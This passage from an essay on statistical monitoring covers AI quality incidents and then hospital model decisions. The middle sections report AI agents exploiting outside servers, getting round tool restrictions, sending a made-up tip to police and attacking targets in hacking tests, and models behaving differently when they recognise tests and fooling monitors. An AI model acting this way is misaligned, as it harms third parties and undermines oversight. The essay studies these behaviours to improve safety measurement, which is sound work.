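Anthropic's own tests missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Rerunning a user's prompt helped little because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, where a routing error can show up.

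### How many answers reveal an intermittent fault?

If 10% of answers normally fail, and every request that meets the fault fails, a fault that affects a share $a$ of requests raises the failure rate from $p_0 = 0.10$ to $p_1 = 0.10 + 0.90a$. The factor is 0.90 because a tenth of those answers would have failed anyway. To detect the rise with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each period needs about

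$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

graded answers. The last column of the table allows for Claude's ability to recover, by assuming that the fault ruins only a quarter of the good answers it touches.

| Share of requests affected | Failure rate if all of them fail | Answers needed per period | Answers needed if a quarter are ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
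| 0.8% | 10.7% | 28,000 | 440,000 |
| 16% | 24.4% | 100 | 1,300 |

A test with a few hundred questions could therefore have caught the routing fault in its worst hour, but would almost certainly have missed it during most of August. Even 28,000 answers are not enough if the usual failure rate changes by a percentage point from week to week, for example because users bring easier or harder tasks.

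A fault with a specific symptom can be detected with far less data. If a fault puts Thai characters into 0.8% of English answers and they never appear otherwise, 200 answers give an 80% chance of seeing at least one case, and one is enough to reveal the fault. Knowing which server produced each answer helps even more. If every request to a server fails, four answers in a row from it will all fail, which would happen on a working server only once in 10,000 times.

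### A fault concentrated in a few users

Users' reports conflicted partly because the routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered a user, it would probably answer the follow-up messages too.

If 1,000 users send 50 requests each, a fault that spoils 0.8% of requests spoils 400 of them. If those failures occur at random, two-thirds of users see none and most of the others see only one. If they always affect the same people, eight users get nothing but failures and the other 992 see none. The overall failure rate is the same in both cases.

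Concentration also makes that overall rate less precise. With 50 graded answers per user, the design effect raises the number of answers needed in each period from 28,000 to about 76,000. But it also makes the fault easy to find by checking users individually. An analyst could grade five answers from each of 200 users and flag any user whose five answers all fail. This has an 80% chance of catching at least one affected user and a 0.2% chance of flagging a healthy one, so 1,000 answers are enough.

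That rule assumes that every healthy user has the same 10% failure rate. Someone who asks very difficult questions might also see five failures in a row, so it is safer to compare each user with their own earlier record, as self-controlled vaccine studies do.

The real fault was less concentrated than in this example. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A fault can reach that many people even when only a small share of requests are misrouted. If the share is 0.8%, a user who starts 45 separate conversations has a 30% chance of meeting the fault at least once.

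### Three product changes in 2026

The second investigation concerned Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes made in March and April 2026:

| Change | Dates in place | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | users who kept the default |
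| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | users who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | users of three models, including the new Opus 4.7 |

A person who had chosen high effort and never took long breaks would have noticed no problem until 16 April. From 10 to 16 April, no up-to-date version of Claude Code had any of the three problems. Weekly complaints might therefore have risen, fallen and risen again, a pattern that a search for a single changepoint can miss.

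Staff quickly established that the API, which other companies' software uses to access the same models, was unaffected. This ruled out a change in the models themselves, so the cause had to be in the products built around them.

Anthropic chose the lower default effort setting because internal tests had shown that it made waits much shorter and answers only slightly less intelligent. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after the company made the setting more visible. The date of the change and the feedback were enough to identify the cause.

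Anthropic took over a week to find the deletion bug. It made Claude forgetful and repetitive, but only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff were in effect testing a different regime from the one their customers used. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate reports of usage limits running out too fast, because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it would normally have stored. The company says that specific, reproducible examples posted by users made the repairs possible.

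The third change was a prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing before release found no harm. Engineers later used ablation, removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring the effect, on a broader set of tests. On one of these tests, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

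A drop that small is hard to establish. Detecting a drop from 70% to 67% correct, for example, would take about 3,800 questions per version if the two versions were tested on separate questions. If both versions answered the same questions, about 780 would be enough, assuming 6% of answers got worse and 3% got better. Testing many lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops by chance. The agreement between two models makes chance less likely here, but both answered the same evaluation, so its quirks may have affected both results.

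All three problems were persistent faults of the product because they would have lasted until someone fixed them. But they were regime effects with respect to the underlying models, which worked normally through the API.

### What can a handful of incidents show?

Language models also work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as web browsers. Serious misbehaviour by agents is rarer than bad answers, so there are often only a few incidents on record. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) presents examples in four categories. Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers to run commands, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their own tool.

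The report's summary of these findings does not give the number of runs in which each behaviour could have occurred. Neither do two detailed accounts of it, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) and 박's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). The Korean summary does say that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds to thousands of times. The exact number matters because one incident in 300 runs is compatible with a rate of almost 2%, and one in 3,000 with a rate of no more than about 0.2%.

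A single case gives little evidence of whether a fault is persistent, as a false tip sent by Claude Haiku 4.5 shows. The model was asked to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it made up a witness statement and sent it to the police. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model may have a stable tendency to invent whatever information a form requires, the instructions may have been too loose, or the run may have landed on an unlucky page. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content.

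Comparing the categories does not separate these explanations. The table in the Korean summary links the server attacks mainly to Mythos models doing research tasks, and the forms to Haiku 4.5 and an unreleased model using computers and websites. Model, task, tools and instructions all changed together, so a difference between two categories could come from any of them, just as one winter's average error could come from $b$ or $u_1$. A test that separates them would have to run each model on each task with the same tools and instructions.

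Anthropic sees a common pattern, which it calls persistence. When Claude cannot finish a task as given, it tends to work around the obstacle instead of stopping. The pattern recurs across several models and tasks, which is better evidence of a lasting tendency than any one incident. But staff found the cases by searching for unintended actions and grouped them afterwards, so the pattern also reflects where they looked.

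### Choosing the denominator

An incident rate can mislead even when its denominator is published. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in which it had reached outside systems. That is about 2 incidents per 100,000 runs. In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident, from transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 8 per billion, some 2,500 times lower than the first rate.

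Neither rate describes the conditions that produced the incidents. All four happened in hacking exercises built by one supplier. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The useful denominator is the number of runs with that misconfiguration, and the rate among those runs could be far higher than 2 per 100,000. It is also debatable whether the numerator should be four incidents or seven runs, because one incident covers four runs of the same exercise in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same target.

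How rare a fault appears also depends on whether it is counted per output or per task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports that monitoring described in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) found attempts to circumvent restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or single outputs. A long task can contain hundreds of completions. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of containing an attempt, about 5% of tasks with 500 completions would contain at least one.

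The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test with a clearer denominator, giving models hacking challenges with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the model's rate of such actions under those conditions is 10% to 36%.

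AISI found such actions in ten of its 122 runs across all models, according to the Chinese news report *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026). If Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of those runs, the other models misbehaved in one of 79. If the runs were independent and the models equally risky, Mythos 5 would account for nine or more of the ten by chance about once in 3,000 times. However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent publicly offered to help others working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. The comparison is still strong evidence that Mythos 5 was worse in this test, but weak evidence about its use without hacking tasks.

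Later counts may not be comparable with these. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. The company has also switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. These measures will make completed incidents rarer even if the models' tendencies stay the same, so it is fairer to compare the number of attempts.

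### Repeating an incident

Researchers can learn more from one incident by replaying it. In the September assessment, Anthropic restarted models from chosen points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 mostly carried on as the evidence that the target was real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

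Replay also showed that an internal research model had stopped an attack by luck. The model stopped once it had identified the target as real, which looked like a reassuring tendency, but it continued attacking in most runs when researchers restarted it from points in the same transcript.

Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing in roughly 30%. Every model faced the same scenario, so the difference cannot come from changed instructions or tools, but it may come from how the models respond to being in a test.

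### A test is also a regime

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, this affects all its test results but not its behaviour in ordinary use, and running more tests does not remove the effect.

A hypothetical model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it recognises a test and 30% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. A new version with the same two rates that recognises 98% of tests has a measured rate of 1.6%. The new version seems more than twice as safe, although it still misbehaves in 30% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test.

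XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of a test that tempted models into crimes such as blackmail. Haiku 4.5 often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Because the test consisted of many variants of three basic scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model recognised them as tests even when it didn't say so. Counting the variants would therefore overstate how much evidence the test provided.

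Counting only the runs in which a model mentions a test underestimates how often it recognises one. In the September assessment, Anthropic cites evaluations from the 2026 system card for Mythos 5 showing that models do not always put all their thinking into words.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. One might discount those actions as effects of the test, and in July Anthropic explained the original incidents largely by Claude's belief that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that biased reasoning had partly produced this belief. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

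Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same pattern when they replicated AISI's test. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Sorting runs into "test" and "real" by the model's stated belief is unreliable, because the model may adopt that belief to justify what it does. The label then depends on the behaviour, as when analysts extend a regime to include one more bad day.

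### Errors and drift in automated graders

Companies cannot have people read millions of answers, so they often use another language model as the grader. The grader's mistakes become part of the measured failure rate. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as graders on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same task. Graders that missed less misbehaviour generally flagged more harmless responses. The researchers also trained a small model on 153,581 further examples, but it improved mainly on misbehaviour similar to its training examples.

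Half the examples in that benchmark are misbehaviour, while in normal use the share is tiny, so false alarms can dominate. Let π be the true rate of misbehaviour, $f$ the grader's false-alarm rate and $m$ its miss rate. The share of answers it flags is

$$\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f$$

If the model misbehaves in 1% of answers (π), and the grader misses 20% of those ($m$) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest ($f$), it flags 5.75% of all answers, and only one flag in seven is correct. If an update to the grader raises $f$ to 7%, it flags 7.7%. A dashboard would show misbehaviour rising by a third, although the model under test has not changed. An analyst who corrected the new figure with the old error rates would estimate the true rate at 3.6%, more than three times the actual 1%.

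Grader drift is easy to test for. Staff can keep a set of human-labelled answers and have the grader re-mark them after every update, which is a frozen replay of the grader instead of the model. They can also have the new grader re-mark last month's answers before comparing them with this month's.

A frozen set of labelled samples does not reveal mistakes that depend on the model's current behaviour. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the target was simulated. A grader's miss rate can therefore rise when a new model produces more convincing arguments, and the dashboard would then show an improvement. Catching these mistakes also requires people to label fresh samples, including answers the grader passed.

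### Sequential tests for language models

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that analysts should monitor the whole history of an interaction instead of treating each prompt and response separately. Each interaction receives a score, such as whether the answer was correct, and a change detector raises an alarm if the scores shift. Xie counts changes to the model, the tools, the documents it retrieves and its refusal policy as possible regime changes. After an alarm, error rates measured under the old regime may need to be estimated again.

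The history matters because users respond to failures. In the example with eight unlucky users, suppose each gives up after five bad answers while everyone else sends the usual 50 requests. The overall failure rate is then 10.07% instead of 10.7%, because the unlucky users send the fewest requests. An analyst who looks only at the average will see almost no sign of the fault, but could find it in a record of who stopped using the product.

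Sequential testing still needs many answers to detect a fault that affects few requests. Suppose the baseline failure rate is known to be exactly 10% and answers are independent. An e-process tuned to the correct new failure rate then reaches the threshold of 20 after about 11,000 answers on average when 0.8% of requests are affected, and after about 40 when 16% are. Continuous monitoring would have detected the routing fault quickly at its peak, but not in its first days unless the company graded thousands of answers a day.

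Other monitors are designed to stop a single bad answer while the model is still writing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple monitor with two based on e-processes. A second model scores each step of the answer, and the simple monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. On mathematics problems, the e-process monitors caught more wrong answers in some settings, but the simple monitor raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the answer. One e-process monitor exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate at the strictest settings on one of the two models.

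The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors that scored answers with a separate checking model caught over 90% of one model's wrong answers, while monitors that used the answering model's own confidence in its words caught about half.

The simple threshold was set using answers known to be safe. In one version, a threshold is acceptable if $(k+1)/(n+1)$ is no larger than the permitted false-alarm rate, where $n$ is the number of safe answers and $k$ is the number of those that would trigger an alarm. For a 5% limit, 99 safe answers allow four false alarms, 19 allow none, and fewer than 19 are not enough to set a threshold. The guarantee also requires the safe answers to come from the same conditions as the monitored answers. A new system prompt that makes answers shorter could change the scores and raise the false-alarm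 rate, even if every answer is still correct.

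## When should one act before the cause is known?

Reversing a change as a precaution, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4, makes sense if it does little harm compared with leaving a real fault in place. The hospital can decide what to do about its triage model in the same way, by considering both the probability of a lasting flaw and the harm each possible mistake would cause.

### From a probability to a decision

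The model predicted 24 intensive-care cases that winter, and 16 occurred. Suppose that, before seeing this record, the staff gave a 20% chance to a persistent bias that leaves the true rate at 8% instead of 12%. They gave 15% to a passing winter effect of the same size and 65% to a sound model. (A conditional bias would add a fourth row to the table below.) A count of 16 is 5.4 times as likely at a true rate of 8% as at 12%. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by how well that explanation predicts the data, then rescales the results to total 100%:

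| Explanation | Prior | Relative likelihood of the record | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent bias | 20% | 5.4 | 43% |
| Passing winter effect | 15% | 5.4 | 32% |
| Chance | 65% | 1 | 25% |

The record is about three times more likely under a persistent bias than under the two rivals combined. This raises the odds of a persistent bias from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. The ratio between the first two rows stays at four to three because data from one winter can't distinguish them.

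Now suppose the hospital could have a senior nurse review every warning before anyone reserves a bed. If the flaw has probability $p$, ignoring it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and the review has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{needless}}$. The review is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + C_{\text{miss}}/C_{\text{needless}}}$$

If ignoring a real flaw costs ten times as much as an unneeded review, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%, and 43% is far above it. The table shows how the decision depends on the prior and on the cost ratio, with the same evidence throughout:

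| Prior | Probability afterwards | Equal costs (threshold 50%) | Ten times (9%) | A hundred times (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | wait | wait | act |
| 5% | 14% | wait | act | act |
| 20% | 43% | wait | act | act |
| 50% | 75% | act | act | act |

Staff will disagree about the prior, but they may not need to agree on one, because at a cost ratio of ten, any prior above about 3% justifies the review.

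Each action has its own threshold, so the same 43% can justify one action and rule out another. Suppose the hospital instead considers cutting every predicted risk by a third. If the model is sound, the cut will make it miss patients who are about to deteriorate. If that mistake is ten times as bad as leaving the over-warning uncorrected, the threshold for the cut is 91%.

The threshold for acting is lower when the action is easy to reverse, because a mistake does less harm. If the hospital can end an unneeded review after one month instead of ten, the cost ratio rises from 10 to 100 and the threshold falls from 9% to 1%.

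### When is more evidence worth the wait?

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, do nothing or order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

For the hospital, the test could be a replay of archived winters. Suppose the replay detects 80% of persistent biases, gives a false alarm 20% of the time, and costs a tenth as much as an unneeded review. With the cost of an unneeded review as the unit, the expected costs are:

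- $10p$ for ignoring the deviation
- $1-p$ for starting the review now
- $0.1 + 2p + 0.2(1-p)$ for running the replay first and following its result

The replay has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between about 4% and 25%. At 43%, it isn't worth running before the review because it cannot change the decision. Even a reassuring result would leave a 16% probability of a persistent bias, which is still above the 9% threshold.

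Waiting also lets harm build up. If the loss from ignoring a real flaw accumulates evenly over a year, and the probability of a flaw is 43%, each month of delay has an expected loss of 0.43 × 10/12, or 0.36. Starting the review now has an expected loss of 0.57, so even a test that was always right would be worth waiting for only if it took less than about seven weeks. The next winter is much further away. The hospital can keep learning during the review if it stores the model's original predictions along with the outcomes.

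### Deming's funnel

Deming demonstrated the harm of tampering with a marble that drops through a funnel onto a target, an experiment that he credited to the statistician Lloyd Nelson. Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, describe four rules for aiming the funnel:

1. Leave it over the target.
2. After each drop, move it from its current position by the opposite of the last error.
3. After each drop, move it to the opposite side of the target from where the marble landed, at the same distance.
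4. Move it directly over the spot where the last marble landed.

Under the second rule, the funnel's position always cancels the previous drop's random error. If $e_t$ is the random error of drop $t$, with variance σ², the marble lands at

$$x_t = e_t - e_{t-1}$$

The two errors are independent, so the variance is 2σ², twice what it would be if nobody moved the funnel. A team that recalibrates a sound model every week by last week's full error doubles its error variance in the same way.

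The third rule produces growing swings from side to side, and the fourth lets the marble wander away from the target. Georgantzas and Orsini compare the fourth rule to on-the-job training in which each new employee trains the next. A monitor that resets its baseline to last month's error rate can have the same problem, since a slow decline in performance may never look like a deviation.

When errors are independent noise, smaller corrections do less damage. *The Funnel Experiment* (Singer and Ben-Gal, 2007) covers a rule that subtracts the average of the last two errors, which raises the variance by half, whereas correcting the full last error doubles it. *Cycle to Cycle Manufacturing Process Control* (Hardt and Siu) describes correcting only a fraction $K$ of each error. The variance eventually becomes $2/(2-K)$ times the original, so correcting a fifth of each error raises it by 11%.

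Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the demonstration seldom applies to continuous industrial processes, where engineers have used active control successfully for decades. The disagreement depends on whether one error helps to predict the next. If successive errors have correlation ρ₁, full compensation gives a variance of $2\sigma^2(1-\rho_1)$, which is lower than the uncorrected $\sigma^2$ when ρ₁ exceeds 0.5. In Hardt and Siu's simulations with correlated disturbances, correction cut the variance by up to half. Deming's warning therefore applies to a process that is stable and on target, and the hospital doesn't know whether its model meets those conditions.

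### When does subtracting a bias help?

Suppose the hospital has an estimate $\hat b$ of its length-of-stay model's persistent bias $b$. The estimate is correct on average and has variance $v$. If the hospital leaves the forecasts alone, the bias contributes $b^2$ to the mean squared error. If it subtracts the estimate, what remains is $b - \hat b$, whose average square is $v$. The correction therefore helps only if

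$$b^2 > v$$

The true bias must be larger than the standard error of its estimate. The funnel's second rule uses a single error as the estimate, so $v$ equals σ².

Subtracting only a fraction $k$ of the estimate leaves

$$E(b - k\hat b)^2 = (1-k)^2b^2 + k^2v$$

This is smallest at $k = b^2/(b^2+v)$, where it equals $b^2v/(b^2+v)$. That is below both $b^2$ and $v$, so the best partial correction always does better than a full correction or none. For the four winters of length-of-stay data, $v$ was 0.295. The table shows the typical remaining bias in days:

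| True bias | No correction | Full correction | Best partial correction | Fraction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 68% |
| 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 90% |

The best fraction depends on the unknown $b$. Using the observed 0.8 days in its place would subtract too much, because noise makes $\hat b^2$ larger than $b^2$ by $v$ on average. Removing that excess gives a rough estimate of $b^2$ of 0.64 − 0.295 = 0.345. The fraction is then 54% and the correction is 0.43 days, which is again shrinkage, here towards zero. A modest correction can therefore be reasonable even though the 0.8 days was not statistically significant and is too weak as evidence to establish a lasting bias. This assumes that forecasts that are too short do as much harm as forecasts that are too long.

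A correction learned in one regime is risky because its standard error is easy to understate. With 50 patients from one winter, case noise alone gives a standard error of 0.42 days, but differences between winters raise it to 1.1 days. Someone who counted only case noise would think a bias of 0.8 days worth subtracting, when a full correction would on average make predictions worse.

Hurricane forecasters made a correction of this kind in 2006. Goerss, in *Prediction of Consensus Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Error*, describes a tool that draws an area around each forecast position, meant to contain the storm's true position about 70–75% of the time. In the eastern North Pacific in 2005, the areas contained it 76–94% of the time, so forecasters made them smaller for 2006. That year the areas contained it only 61–68% of the time; without the change, the figure would have been 65–72%, close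 to the target. Goerss reports that the adjustment was removed for 2007.

Corrections based on several seasons did better, though unevenly. Goerss used Atlantic errors from 2001–05 to correct two consensus forecasts for 2006. At five days, one forecast's average error fell from 242 to 240 nautical miles, while the other's rose from 216 to 227. In the eastern Pacific, a correction moved forecasts west for storms that started south of 15°N and east for those that started farther north. It reduced the five-day error from 225 to 180 nautical miles, but this large gain comes from only one season.

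An automatic correction can allow for noise. Lade, Krishna J. and Kumar (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*, keep a running average of a model's errors and subtract it only when it is large relative to their usual scatter. They scored prediction intervals on width and missed outcomes. In simulations where the level of a series shifted permanently and nobody retrained the model, the correction improved the score by up to 32%. On three real datasets with no clear shift, it made the score 5–15% worse, although these differences were not statistically significant.

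Autocorrelation may be part of the reason. Lade and colleagues calculate that noise alone should trigger the correction about 3.5% of the time, but they assume that errors are independent. If successive errors had a correlation of 0.6, the figure would be about 27%.

Manufacturers have a different rule for a machine whose initial setting is off target but doesn't change afterward. Under Grubbs' harmonic rule, the operator corrects the whole of the first error, half of the second, a third of the third, and so on. The total correction always equals the average error the machine would have shown without any adjustment. *Small sample performance of some statistical setup adjustment methods* (2003) finds the rule robust over short production runs, as long as no further shift occurs. The rule suits a newly installed model with a constant bias. But if the bias changes after 20 corrections, the next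 correction removes only about a twentieth of the new error.

### Which response does the evidence warrant?

Correcting a model's output is only one of the available responses, and most of the others require less certainty about how long the deviation will last:

| Response | Main cost if unneeded | Evidence that warrants it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate logs, data feeds and saved inputs | staff time | a deviation outside the usual range, or one report of a serious failure |
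| Add sampling | reviewers' time | rival explanations that new cases could separate |
| Restrict use | slower care for one group | possible severe harm in a group that staff can identify |
| Roll back | loss of the new version's improvements | errors that began with an update, or a paired comparison that favours the old version |
| Retrain or recalibrate | a new bias if the effect passes | the same error in several regimes, or a cause known to be lasting |

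Extra samples should come from whichever regime would distinguish the remaining explanations, such as the next summer if the main alternative to persistent bias is a winter effect. Restricting the model's use can protect patients however long the problem lasts. Engineers can also roll back the model without understanding the fault, but this won't help if the cause lies in the patients or in a data feed that both versions use.

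Retraining depends most on the deviation lasting, and many teams trigger it with a drift alarm. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) point out that such alarms ignore the expense of retraining and the added risk that usually comes with deploying a new model. They tested several methods on a model that predicts whether electricity prices will rise or fall. The best schedule in hindsight had no retrainings when retraining was expensive and 5.6 on average when it was cheap. A standard drift detector triggered one retraining on average in both cases.

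Their own method forecasts the errors of the current model and of a retrained one, then compares cautious estimates of the total cost. It retrained 0.1 times on average when the cost of retraining was high and 2.5 times when it was low, and it had the lowest overall cost among the practical methods on six of seven datasets. But it learns from the records of earlier models, which a hospital with one model and one winter of data doesn't have.

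### Acting early on severe harms

Proving a lasting bias can take longer than the model will stay in use, and the delay puts patients at risk. If the model may be assigning almost no risk to patients in septic shock, missing a real flaw could easily do a thousand times as much harm as an unneeded review. The threshold for acting would then fall to a 0.1% chance that the flaw is real, and a single well-documented case may be enough to meet it.

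Frequent early action can cause alarm fatigue. At a threshold of 9%, about ten of every eleven interventions that only just qualify will be unnecessary. The formula treats the cost of each as fixed, but nurses may ignore a review after ten needless ones. The hospital can limit this by sending weak alerts to a small technical team first. If the team passes on 80% of real faults and dismisses 80% of false alerts, an alert that starts with a 9% chance of being real has a 29% chance if it reaches the nurses.

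Early action can also give up a sure benefit to avoid a harm that is only possible. A flawed triage model may still catch deteriorating patients whom busy staff would miss, and switching it off loses those catches immediately. A fair comparison is between the model and whatever would replace it, which may make worse errors. Restricting the model's use for feverish patients would keep most of the benefit, but this isn't possible if nobody can tell which patients are at risk.

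A warning about a signal that later fades may also make people trust the next warning less. The CDC and FDA disclosed the stroke signal without changing vaccination advice. Silence could have damaged trust more if the signal had leaked, although nobody can observe how the public would have reacted.

These objections are strongest against drastic steps and weakest against small, reversible ones. The risk of severe harm is by itself a poor reason to recalibrate, because a needless recalibration can also cause severe harm.

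### Writing down an unresolved deviation

A temporary measure tends to become permanent when nobody remembers why it began. The hospital's record should therefore list the regimes observed, the explanations that remain, and the observation that would separate them. For the triage model, the entry might read:

> From December to February, version 1 predicted 24 intensive-care cases among 200 patients, and 16 occurred. We have observed only one winter at one hospital, so a persistent bias, a winter effect and chance all remain possible. A replay of saved records showed no change in the model. A senior nurse will review every warning until we have results for 400 summer patients. If the model predicts 48 cases among them and 40 or fewer occur, we will treat a persistent bias as the leading explanation. Otherwise the review will end, and we will check again next winter.

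With a cut-off of 40, the summer data have a real chance of changing the decision. A count of 40 or fewer cases has about a 94% chance of occurring if the bias is persistent, compared with a 12% chance if the true rate has returned to 12%. Such a count would raise the probability of a persistent bias from 43% to about 85%, while a higher count would lower it to about 5%, below the threshold for the review. These figures leave out any effect specific to that summer.

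The record should also state the priors and losses used in the decision, so that a colleague who disagrees can redo the calculation. It should say how many measures and patient groups the staff examined before they noticed this deviation. If the hospital applies a correction, the record should give the date the correction will lapse unless new evidence supports it. Otherwise an adjustment made for one mild winter could still be lowering predicted risks years later.
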